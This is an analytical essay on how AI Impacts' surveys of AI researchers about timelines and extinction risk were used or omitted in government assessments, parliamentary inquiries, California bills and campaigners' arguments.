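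The need for agreement may also have played a part, since a verbal range that covers almost every expert's opinion is easier to agree on than a percentage. Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among the advisory panel on the interim report, and members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, did so. He objected that the tone was excessively negative and could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. A percentage for human extinction is unlikely to have reassured him, and it would probably have dominated the press coverage.

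Agreement among nominees is a plausible reason for the cautious wording, but the evidence for it is circumstantial because it concerns only the process. No record shows that anyone on the panel objected to the survey or that any draft contained its figures, and the writers had full discretion over the text.

Lack of time could explain why the report cited the survey so briefly in May 2024. The preprint was only four months old, and Bengio acknowledged in a closing note that the short schedule had left many issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. He expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how convincing a study was given its methods. The writers had until December 2024 to finish that edition, but it cited the survey just as briefly and did not comment on its response rate, the wording of its questions or the spread of its answers.

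The remaining possibility is that the writers doubted the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a senior adviser to the interim report, may have doubted it, since he had declined to take it. The January 2025 edition also notes that AI progress had often exceeded experts' expectations on widely used tests, which is a reason to be wary of their forecasts in general. In a note added just before publication, Bengio wrote that a new OpenAI model, o3, had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. But the edition does not say that researchers' dates are unreliable, and that concern would have applied more to the forecasts, which it cites, than to the estimates of catastrophe, which it does not.

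### How Bengio used the survey elsewhere

Bengio, at least, was willing to use the survey's results on risk in other work. In February 2025, a month after the first full edition came out, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that companies should stop racing to build AI agents that can do almost anything a person can. They proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of both the interim report and the first full edition, co-wrote the paper with Bengio, Cohen and 10 others.

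The International AI Safety Report cites the survey twice in its executive summary. It first pairs the survey with the Statement on AI Risk, as evidence that many AI researchers are concerned about human extinction. This claim is about how severe the harm could be, and it doesn't need a number. The report later says that a large number of machine learning researchers see a "significant probability (greater than 10%)" of catastrophic outcomes, including extinction, from the creation of superintelligence.

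That is a fair summary with two small inaccuracies. The survey's threshold shares represent a large number of people, but they include everyone who answered exactly 10%. The second inaccuracy is that the survey asked about HLMI and advanced AI in general, not about superintelligence.

The figure helps Bengio and colleagues argue that a risk of unknown probability is too large to ignore. They appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should proceed with great care when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. They concede that the likelihood of losing control of AI is very hard to establish, but after citing the survey and adding that their own arguments support the same conclusion, they describe the risk as one of "non-negligible likelihood". Their case for caution does not depend on the survey, because the precautionary principle applies even when the likelihood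 is unknown, but without the survey a sceptic could more easily dismiss the danger as remote.

A scientist could reasonably apply different standards to an argument signed by 13 people than to a synthesis that governments have agreed to support. Even so, the paper makes it unlikely that Bengio or Mindermann thought the survey's risk figures were too weak to quote. The only survey finding policymakers would have read in the January 2025 edition's discussion of loss of control was that some researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before.

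## The survey in assessments by governments and international bodies

In the journal article on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offer AI researchers' predictions as evidence for decision-makers, including governments at the state, national and international level. The UK government had already used earlier surveys this way in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit, which gives a date for human-level AI from the 2022 survey and two others. Neither that paper nor the later International AI Safety Report includes a survey estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

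Three other assessments covered the same questions of timing and risk. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* accompanied the discussion paper in October 2023. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with five other dangers, including nuclear war and asteroids. An advisory body ran its own poll of experts for the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

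None of the four documents is a statement of policy. Government staff produced both British papers, but each carries a notice that it is not government policy. Willis and colleagues work for RAND, a research organisation, and their report carries a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion. The members of the UN body served in a personal capacity, and none of them had to endorse every point. A figure's inclusion in one of these documents therefore shows that advisers thought it worth a government's attention, but not that it was officially accepted.

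The British papers were published before the 2023 results. The government updated the web versions of both in April 2025, more than a year after those results came out, but kept the older survey figures.

| Assessment | Who produced it | When advanced AI might arrive | How likely a catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | Government | More than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, from the 2022 survey and two others | No percentage; cites two scientists and the Statement on AI Risk |
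| Government Office for Science, October 2023 | Government | 50% chance by a date between 2040 and 2068, from surveys; 2025 to never, from experts consulted | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Research organisation, for a US department | Deeply uncertain | Deeply uncertain |
| United Nations, September 2024 | Independent advisory body | No date; a poll about the next 18 months | No probability; 42% of experts polled were concerned about unintended actions by AI systems |

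### A one-in-ten chance by 2035

In its discussion paper, the UK government cites surveys when considering whether developers might soon build highly autonomous AI agents that do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. It wrote that, in some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw more than a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, but warned in the same sentence that the surveys had drawn criticism.

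The figure takes up half a sentence, and an endnote lists the three surveys: AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022, and one by Zhang and colleagues. The note gives the number of respondents as 406, 296 and 734, although AI Impacts gives 352 and 738 for its own surveys. It gives the response rate as 17% for the 2022 survey and 20% for the other two. Researchers had checked those two for signs of bias and found nothing significant, but the government added that they could have missed some.

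The sentence avoids the common mistake of reading a 10% chance as 10% of researchers. "Median respondent" is a little loose, since AI Impacts' published dates are combined forecasts. But the 2022 survey's date for a 10% chance was 2029, which leaves a comfortable margin.

The government could just as accurately have cited the 2022 survey's date for a 50% chance, which was 2060. It chose a lower probability, which gave a date within 12 years. That choice makes sense in a paper about risk because a government preparing for a dangerous technology needs to know how early it could arrive. But someone reading only that sentence would not learn that the researchers thought a much later date more likely.

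In the next paragraph of the discussion paper, the government added some of the missing context, writing that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match human performance in general within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. The first part fits the 2022 survey well, but the second is harder to reconcile with it, because 48% of the respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 10% chance. For this claim the government cited a survey of researchers who work on language and an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

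The discussion paper took a date from AI Impacts' series of surveys, but it also cited the group's work as evidence that experts misjudge progress. The government said that AI had far exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short of them in others, and cited an analysis that scored the forecasts from the 2016 survey, an earlier one in the series.

The date mattered little because the survey figure was only an illustration. The government's main conclusion was that AI risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood", and that conclusion would have stood without the figure.

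### A range wide enough for both surveys

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, was more doubtful about surveys. It pointed out that they used different questions and definitions, and that they could suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. It was almost as wary of quantitative forecasts in general, which often predict technological progress too early or too late and can leave out laws, public acceptance and organisational culture. It cites surveys from as early as 1973, including AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022.

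It nevertheless summarised surveys from 2011 to 2022 as giving a 50% likelihood of human-level AI by some year between 2040 and 2068. The range reflects disagreement, but it is so wide that newer evidence would hardly have changed it. The HLMI dates from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 2060 and 2047, both fall inside it, so an official who relied on the range would not have noticed the thirteen-year shift that AI Impacts considered one of its main findings.

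The range also leaves out the 2022 survey's forecast for full automation of labor, which was almost a century later than the end of the range. The Government Office for Science did not mention how much the answer depended on the definition of "human-level AI".

Alongside the surveys, the paper reported its own experts' views. More than 50 people contributed, and their estimated dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. According to a note in the paper, the contributors were not a representative sample, but the spread of their answers was a good indication of how uncertain experts were.

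The Government Office for Science also warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, because companies need to attract investors and users. That is a reason to pay more attention to a large anonymous survey, since anonymous answers don't help a respondent's employer attract investors, but a survey cannot correct for sincere enthusiasm. The office also argued that a system's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, and that a system could be dangerous without matching humans at everything, which gave it another reason to put little weight on predicted dates.

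It therefore gave policymakers five scenarios for 2030. In one, a large company launches a system that appears to be AGI. In another, progress disappoints and investors move on to other technologies. The scenarios have no probabilities because they are meant to help officials check whether a policy would work in very different futures.

The 2022 survey's estimate of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 could have given a rough idea of how seriously to take the AGI scenario, although HLMI must be cheaper than human workers, which the scenario does not require of its system. But attaching a number to one scenario might have led officials to ignore the others.

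The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)* explains that it deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of the experts consulted thought that managing the risks would require policy intervention. That is reasonable for testing policies, but it makes the set as a whole gloomier than the 2023 survey's respondents, most of whom thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

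### What "highly unlikely" means

The Government Office for Science gave no percentage for existential risk. It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought one "highly unlikely". It defined existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse, which is broader than the survey's extinction-level outcome because a society can collapse and later recover.

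The same paper reproduces the probability yardstick of British intelligence analysts, which assigns a range of percentages to each standard phrase. A "remote chance" is anything up to 5% on that scale, and "highly unlikely" means 10% to 20%. If the yardstick applies to the sentence about existential risk, many experts saw a risk at least as high as the survey's medians of 5% to 10%. Most readers would probably imagine a much smaller risk. The paper may not use "highly unlikely" in its technical sense, since it is describing other people's opinions, but the ambiguity shows how imprecise a verbal estimate can be.

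On the same scale, the 2023 survey's 5% median for "future AI advances" would count as a "remote chance", and its 16.2% mean would fall in the next category up, "highly unlikely".

In the discussion paper, which is vaguer still, the UK government wrote that many experts considered the likelihood of losing control very low, and that many thought it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. The same person could hold both views. A researcher who gives a 5% chance of an extinction-level outcome thinks it improbable and may still find it alarming. The survey's median answer suggests that this position is common.

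The government cited little evidence for the two groups. For the sceptics, it cited one opinion article, by Bender and Hanna, which argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the worried experts, it cited public warnings by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the Statement on AI Risk, whose signatories included more than 100 AI professors. Bengio was also one of the eight experts who reviewed the paper. As with the International AI Safety Report, readers cannot tell from the paper how common either view was.

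The government used the survey's timeline forecasts but left out its results on risk, which would have helped. A low response rate can't fully explain the omission, since the same people answered both sets of questions. But the low rate may have seemed a bigger problem for the risk results, because alarmed researchers had more reason to reply and few people had answered the direct questions about risk in 2022.

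Criticism of the 2022 survey had also centred on the risk results. When the Government Office for Science warned about selection bias, it cited an article in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised the survey's best-known risk result. Mitchell questioned whether half of AI researchers really believe there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

### Numbers for asteroids but not for AI

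The American assessment is the clearest case against quoting such figures. In 2022, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. In the resulting assessment, Willis and colleagues gave numerical estimates where they could. They estimated that an asteroid about three kilometres across strikes the Earth roughly every 10 million years and that a volcanic supereruption occurs about every 15,000 years. For AI, their summary calls the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions, among other things.

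Willis and colleagues devote a section to why probabilities are not their main focus, first citing a lack of evidence. Asteroids leave craters and astronomers can track their orbits, but AI has never caused a global catastrophe. When data are scarce, analysts sometimes use structured elicitation, a formal method of getting numerical estimates from experts. Willis and colleagues expect this to "likely fall short" for very new or poorly understood risks, and would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future.

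AI Impacts' survey is open to this objection. In structured elicitation, experts usually receive background material and can often question one another's reasoning. The survey's respondents only filled in an online questionnaire.

The second reason, Willis and colleagues argue, is that reducing six such different risks to numbers on one scale would lose more information than it gained. Governments often do this to rank dangers, multiplying the probability of each event by its consequences. Willis and colleagues instead describe how each disaster could unfold, what it would do and where someone could intervene. Officials can use these descriptions to decide how to act, which they could not do from a 5% chance of extinction alone.

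The survey was also a poor fit for the question Congress had asked. None of its questions about extinction gives a probability for the next 30 years. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within that period, but it does not indicate how much harm the machines will cause.

These are good reasons for caution, but Willis and colleagues did not apply them evenly in their summary. They call the true probability of nuclear war unknowable, yet report that estimates for the 21st century range from negligible to more than 80%. That range is too wide to plan with, but it shows how much experts disagree. Willis and colleagues could have summarised opinion on AI in the same way, using the spread of answers to the 2023 survey. Scholars have studied nuclear war for much longer, which may justify more trust in those estimates, but such a wide range doesn't suggest that the extra study has produced agreement.

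Without a range, "deeply uncertain" is easy to misread. One official may take it to mean the danger is too speculative to matter, and another that it could be very large. Willis and colleagues partly anticipate this problem in a footnote explaining that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability. They also acknowledge that ambiguity about likelihood leads to disputes over which risks to prioritize.

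The assessment lists strong measures even though it gives no probability for an AI catastrophe. Its options for making one less likely include a pause in development until safety protocols exist. It also forecasts a rise in the risk from AI over the next decade, although the size and speed of that rise are uncertain. Its five recommendations for governments, which include more research and closer international cooperation, apply to all six dangers and do not depend on a probability for any of them.

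### The United Nations' own poll

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence commissioned a new poll of experts, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which 348 people in 68 countries answered between 13 and 25 May 2024. It asked respondents how concerned they were, on a five-point scale from "not concerned" to "very concerned", that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months".

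The poll therefore differed from the 2023 survey in almost every respect that affects the result.

| | UN poll | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 348 AI experts from many disciplines, invited largely through UN networks | 2,778 authors who had published at six leading AI venues |
| What they estimated | Their level of concern | Probabilities of long-run outcomes, and their level of concern about 11 scenarios |
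| Period | 18 months | No limit or 100 years for extinction; 30 years for the scenarios |
| Most widespread concern | Damage to the integrity of information, 78% | Spread of false information, 86% |
| Result on AI acting outside human control | 42% concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions | Median 10% chance of an extinction-level outcome from loss of control |

The United Nations invited experts to its poll from the contacts of its advisory body and of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and kept adding people to improve the balance between groups. This helped it to reach every region, which mattered to a body whose main complaint was that much of the world had no say in AI governance. AI Impacts started its survey from a fixed list of authors, so outsiders can calculate the response rate and compare those who answered with those who didn't. The UN poll has no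 such list, so its percentages describe only the people who took part.

Despite these differences, the two groups ranked the dangers similarly. False or misleading information came first in both. In the UN poll, 75% were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, and 74% about inequality arising from control of the technology. Concern was lowest about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, at 42%, and unintended interactions between systems, at 38%. AI systems with the wrong goals also came near the bottom when Grace and colleagues ranked the 2023 survey's scenarios by extreme concern.

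The UN poll asked only about the next 18 months, so an official could not safely conclude from it that most experts are unworried about losing control of AI. Someone who expected a disaster in 2040 could truthfully answer "not concerned" and still have given a high probability of extinction in the AI Impacts survey, which allowed for events that far away. For such a short period, 42% is a fairly high figure. However, the example in the question also included deceptive or manipulative behaviour by AI systems, so some of the 42% may have had much smaller harms in mind than a permanent loss of control.

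The United Nations tried to correct the impression that experts were relaxed about unintended harms. It added that one in six of those who were very concerned about such harms expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. But few people had chosen "very concerned" for either kind of unintended harm, so this figure represents fewer than 20 people.

The advisory body used the poll mainly to show that experts felt a sense of urgency and that their views varied by region and gender. It took this variation as a reason to include more kinds of people when defining shared risks. The poll made the body's proposals, such as an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue, seem more pressing, but the case for them rested mostly on gaps in existing governance and did not depend on how worried the experts were. For example, 118 countries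 had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN.

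## The survey in hearings, inquiries and bills

Committees receive figures from witnesses and written submissions, and members may repeat them in hearings and debates. Some figures then appear in committee reports, and a few reach a bill or the official analysis that sets out the case for it. Almost nothing from the 2023 survey appears at these later stages. British and Australian committees used none of its figures in their passages on catastrophic risk, and neither did two committees that analysed California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The closest match, a forecast in a House of Lords report, came from older surveys.

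This finding is most certain for those official texts and less certain for the earlier stages, because the Australian inquiry alone received at least 160 submissions, any of which may quote the survey. Three web searches found no testimony to the US Congress that cited the survey, but a web search can easily miss a figure in a long transcript. It is still unclear whether the survey came up in Canadian committee hearings or in the official case for New York's RAISE Act.

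### An older forecast in the House of Lords

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, before the 2023 survey existed. Its call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the trade association techUK. The committee was still hearing witnesses on 28 November, but those witnesses could not have quoted the survey's results, which AI Impacts released more than a month later. The committee itself had a little time to quote them, because its report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), came out in February and cites a web page that the committee consulted on 25 January, three weeks after the release.

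The committee wrote that some surveys of "industry respondents" predicted a 10% chance of human-level intelligence by 2035, while others thought such developments unlikely and not a concern. It took both points from the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit. The paper's figure came partly from the 2022 survey, and the forecast changed both in the paper and in the committee's version.

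| Stage | Form of the claim |
|---|---|
| 2022 survey | Combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 |
| UK government paper, October 2023 | Median machine learning researcher sees more than a 10% chance by 2035; the surveys have drawn criticism |
| House of Lords report, February 2024 | Surveys of "industry respondents" predict a 10% chance by 2035 |
| House of Lords debate, November 2024 | One member quotes the report's "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk |

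AI Impacts sent its surveys to authors of research papers, whether they worked for a company or a university, so the committee was wrong to call those who answered "industry respondents". The committee had warned at the start of the same chapter that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk, so a reader who thought the forecast came from industry would have a reason to discount it. The committee also left out the government's warning about criticism of the surveys and shortened "more than 10%" to 10%, which turned a minimum into an estimate.

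That last change weakens the forecast's support for the committee's conclusion. After setting out the forecast and the views of several witnesses, the committee wrote that the evidence indicated a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks. It thought it almost certain that these would not materialise within three years and highly likely that they would not within a decade. If such a disaster requires human-level AI, a 10% chance of that AI by 2035 means at most a 10% chance of disaster by then, whereas "more than 10%" gives no upper limit. The 2023 survey would have weakened the argument further, because its combined forecast reached 10% eight years earlier, in 2027.

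The committee's wording makes its estimate ambiguous. On the yardstick British intelligence analysts use, a disaster that is highly likely not to happen within a decade has a 10% to 20% chance of happening, which is more than a "remote chance". The committee probably did not mean a chance that high, and could have prevented that reading by giving a percentage.

The committee based its conclusion on testimony as well as the forecast. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, told members that he did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that these models lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which an AI system would seem to need in order to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years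 to fix such shortcomings. The committee could have reached the same conclusion from this testimony alone, so the forecast illustrated the conclusion but was not needed to support it.

The survey also illustrated a case for calm. The committee hoped that concern about existential risk would decline, and it urged the government not to be distracted from AI's opportunities and from smaller, more immediate risks. But it wanted the new AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how AI could cause disasters on the scale of 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, and of the warning signs. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told members that no agreed warning signs existed. The committee gave no percentage for the danger and thought such a disaster unlikely within three years.

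Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, more than ten months after the 2023 results were published. In the debate, recorded in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger used the committee's own words to argue for more concern. He pointed out that it had accepted a non-zero likelihood of existential risk and had all but ruled it out only for the next three years, which he did not find very reassuring. To show that serious people shared his worry, he described a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize. The survey could have shown that such worries went well beyond a few famous scientists.

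### A signed commitment in Australia

The survey was absent from the Australian Senate's inquiry on adopting AI, although the inquiry took evidence in 2024, after the results came out. The participants included people who feared a catastrophe. In May, the software engineer Hunter Jay wrote to the committee that he was worried people were understating the gravity of AI development. Jay (2024) later published the letter in *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*. Soroush Pour, who runs the AI company Harmony Intelligence, gave evidence at a hearing. In a press release that August, distributed by Medianet (2024), Pour warned that the next generation of AI models could pose grave risks to public safety and called for an Australian AI safety institute.

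The same release cited a survey of the public rather than AI researchers. Research from the University of Queensland had found that 80% of Australians considered AI risk a global priority, and that most respondents wanted their government to focus on "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". The release also mentioned a joint submission to the inquiry by more than 40 Australian AI experts. For a senator, a poll of Australians has an advantage over one of researchers around the world because it covers voters, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is real.

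The committee did not base the argument in its final report on either kind of survey (Australian Senate, 2024). It gave four paragraphs to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, after longer passages on bias, errors, transparency, privacy and deepfakes. In those four paragraphs, the committee described systems that might help design chemical weapons or evade human control, then discussed the Bletchley Declaration. Australia and 27 other signatories had agreed the declaration at the British summit in November 2023, accepting that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

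The committee drew here on a submission from Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group. The group argued that, by signing the declaration, Australia had committed itself to developing policies on the risks, supporting international research on AI safety and cooperating more closely with other countries. This argument relied on a diplomatic commitment rather than a probability. That made it effective in a parliament, because a government can more easily question an estimate by anonymous researchers than disown a declaration it has signed.

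The committee did use figures elsewhere in the same chapter. It cited a Stanford University index that scored AI models out of 100 on how much their developers disclosed. OpenAI's GPT-4 received 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. It also cited an estimate that an Australian would need 46 hours a month to read every privacy policy they encountered. These figures supported the committee's complaint that large technology companies had given evasive answers about their use of personal data.

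Senators' avoidance of talk of extinction does not fully explain the survey's absence, because the survey also had results that fitted the committee's priorities. The committee called the use of AI-generated material to harm democracy and erode trust "perhaps one of the most significant risks of AI", and the spread of false information had topped the survey's list of concerns. On this subject, the committee relied on a submission from the Department of Home Affairs.

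The Australian Government (2026) replied to the committee in March 2026, under headings about capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Jay was pleased that the government was setting up an AI safety institute, as his submission had recommended, but complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that it had ignored "the two most important risk categories of this technology". The most alarming reasons for creating the institute had largely dropped out during the process.

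### California and the charge of "speculative fiction"

The debate over California's SB 1047 was the best opportunity to cite the survey, because opponents directly denied that the danger was real. The version of state senator Scott Wiener's bill that a Senate committee considered in April 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model at the time. Their developers would have had to test for dangerous capabilities, write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would force companies to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", for which there was "no basis in reality".

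The California Senate Judiciary Committee's official analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), answers this objection by citing experts. The committee's staff wrote that the objection contradicted the clear public statements of industry leaders and leading academics. They quoted the Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill, and then Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both supported the bill. Earlier in the analysis, they quoted at length from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

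The survey would have strengthened one part of this answer, because a critic could dismiss the signatories as a vocal few more easily than the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. It could not have replaced Hinton and Bengio, because they had endorsed this particular bill, while the survey's respondents had expressed no view on testing, safety plans or shutdowns. It also would not have settled whether the threats had a basis in reality, since a survey records what researchers believe and not why.

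The survey was also poorly suited to the bill's legal test. The harms listed in the April version included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. A developer could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that someone might use it to cause such harm. A court applying that test would need evidence about a specific model and its safeguards, so a median estimate of the chance that AI in general will cause human extinction at an unspecified time would not help it.

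Even so, the bill's supporters had good reason to cite the survey when they argued that the state should act at all. In the part of its letter that the committee printed, the Center for AI Safety relied instead on its own statement, a warning from the head of the US financial regulator, a declaration by American and Chinese scientists and a comment by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The METR comment had an advantage over any forecast because it concerned the next generation of models and came from people who had tested the current one. METR wrote that it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm.

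The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, opens with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter that current and former employees of leading AI companies had published that month. The letter mentioned "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee's staff reused those words in their own assessment, calling the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger.

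For most of the remaining background, the Assembly staff copied several pages from the Senate committee's analysis, including its passages on the two open letters. Copying saves time but gives the first analysis a lasting influence. The Assembly analysis therefore included the Statement on AI Risk but, like the Senate analysis, omitted the survey.

The Assembly staff used leaked specifications for GPT-4 from a social media post to show that a small amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour, while noting that the specifications "may not be entirely reliable". They could have included the survey's results with a similar warning, so high standards of evidence do not explain the omission. Wiener's statement, which both committees printed, contains no estimate of risk either. It describes AI's benefits, recalls what happened when earlier technologies grew unchecked and presents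 the bill as a set of reasonable precautions. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before the Assembly hearing, so he may have seen little need to mention extinction.

The surveys that did feature in the public argument over SB 1047 were of voters, and they offered evidence of public backing for either vote. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, reported strong support for the bill in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. A rival memo by Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported great concern that such legislation might hamper innovation and a two-to-one preference for leaving the matter to the federal government.

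### The successor bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a framework for regulation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a September hearing, introduces the subject by stating that SB 1047 had sought to prevent catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of", and then discusses the working group.

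A threshold share from the survey could have put a number on "many". But by this point California had a source better suited to lawmakers, because the working group had written for the state and made recommendations that a committee could turn into clauses. In an earlier analysis, *SB 53*, from July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the group's recommendation to use outside assessors. It proposed annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The survey contained nothing as specific. Its nearest equivalent was the majority support for AI safety research, whereas SB 53 was about what companies must do and disclose.

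### Individual estimates in Congress

Members of the US Congress have described the same disagreements that the survey measured, though not necessarily with numbers. In opening remarks at a US House hearing during the Congress that began in January 2025, a subcommittee member said that some experts thought artificial general intelligence was just a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. The remarks described the range of opinion fairly but did not indicate where most researchers stood. The 2023 survey's combined forecast would have assigned some probability to both views.

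Congressional committees have often preferred witnesses with inside knowledge. The witnesses at a September 2024 Senate subcommittee hearing on "insiders' perspectives" included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Senators can ask such people what they saw and press them on their answers. This isn't possible with an anonymous survey, because the respondents can't be identified and the researchers can explain only how they ran it.

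The extinction probabilities cited around Congress have tended to be individual estimates. Senator Bernie Sanders asked a panel of researchers whether predictions of existential risk were exaggerated, according to Citizen Portal, a website that publishes automatic summaries of public meetings. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster might be higher than the figures people usually cited. In an article on a Sanders briefing about AI, the news site Common Dreams gave Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. Its article on an AI bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar quoted Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at above 10%. Because journalists chose the last two figures, these are better evidence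 of the public argument around the bill than of its official justification.

These estimates are more alarming than the survey's typical answer. The median was only 5%, even on the question that covered a century. The mean of 14.4% was near the middle of Hinton's range, but for a period more than three times as long. A politician who wanted to convey urgency would therefore weaken their case by citing the survey's median instead of Hinton's figure. An opponent could cite the median to show that Hinton was more worried than most of his colleagues, but would have to concede that the typical researcher saw a 5% chance of disaster.

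## How campaigners for stronger controls used the figures

Campaigners for stronger controls on AI quoted AI Impacts' surveys more freely than legislators did, and one comparison became a model for their arguments. They argued that nobody would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Since half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity, they said, companies should not be free to expose everyone to that risk.

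Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, made the comparison famous in early 2023. They had already warned about social media in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Their figure came from the 2022 survey, because the 2023 survey had not yet taken place.

### Three versions of the aeroplane

Harris and Raskin used the plane comparison in a talk shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. They said that half of all AI researchers put the risk of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. Near the end of the talk, they repeated the figure and added that companies were racing to put humanity on that plane.

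The "half of AI researchers" figure came from the 2022 survey's question about loss of control, which 162 people answered. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the phrase therefore meant 81 people, according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Harris and Raskin also left out the part of the question about permanent disempowerment.

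The aeroplane comparison reached a much larger audience on 24 March 2023, when Harris and Raskin wrote a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opened with the comparison and restored the words about disempowerment. But they wrote that half of the "over 700" people surveyed by AI Impacts put the risk at 10% or more, although most of the 738 respondents were never asked that question. They also attributed the risk to future AI systems in general. The median answer to that broader question was 5%, so fewer than half of the 149 people who answered it gave 10% or more.

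A third version appeared in Raskin's NBC television interview, *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*. The presenter, Lester Holt, reported that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This figure was correct and came from the general question, which had far more answers. When Raskin described the aeroplane, Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Holt also asked Raskin for his own view of the risk, and Raskin said he didn't know.

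The three versions fared differently when the 2023 results came out.

| Version | Outcome that researchers estimated | Share giving 10% or more, 2022 survey | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Extinction-level outcome from loss of control | Half of 162 | 51% of 661 |
| New York Times essay | Extinction-level outcome from future AI in general | Fewer than half of 149 | 47% of 1,321 |
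| NBC interview | Extremely bad long-run outcome | 48% of 559 | 38% of 2,704 |

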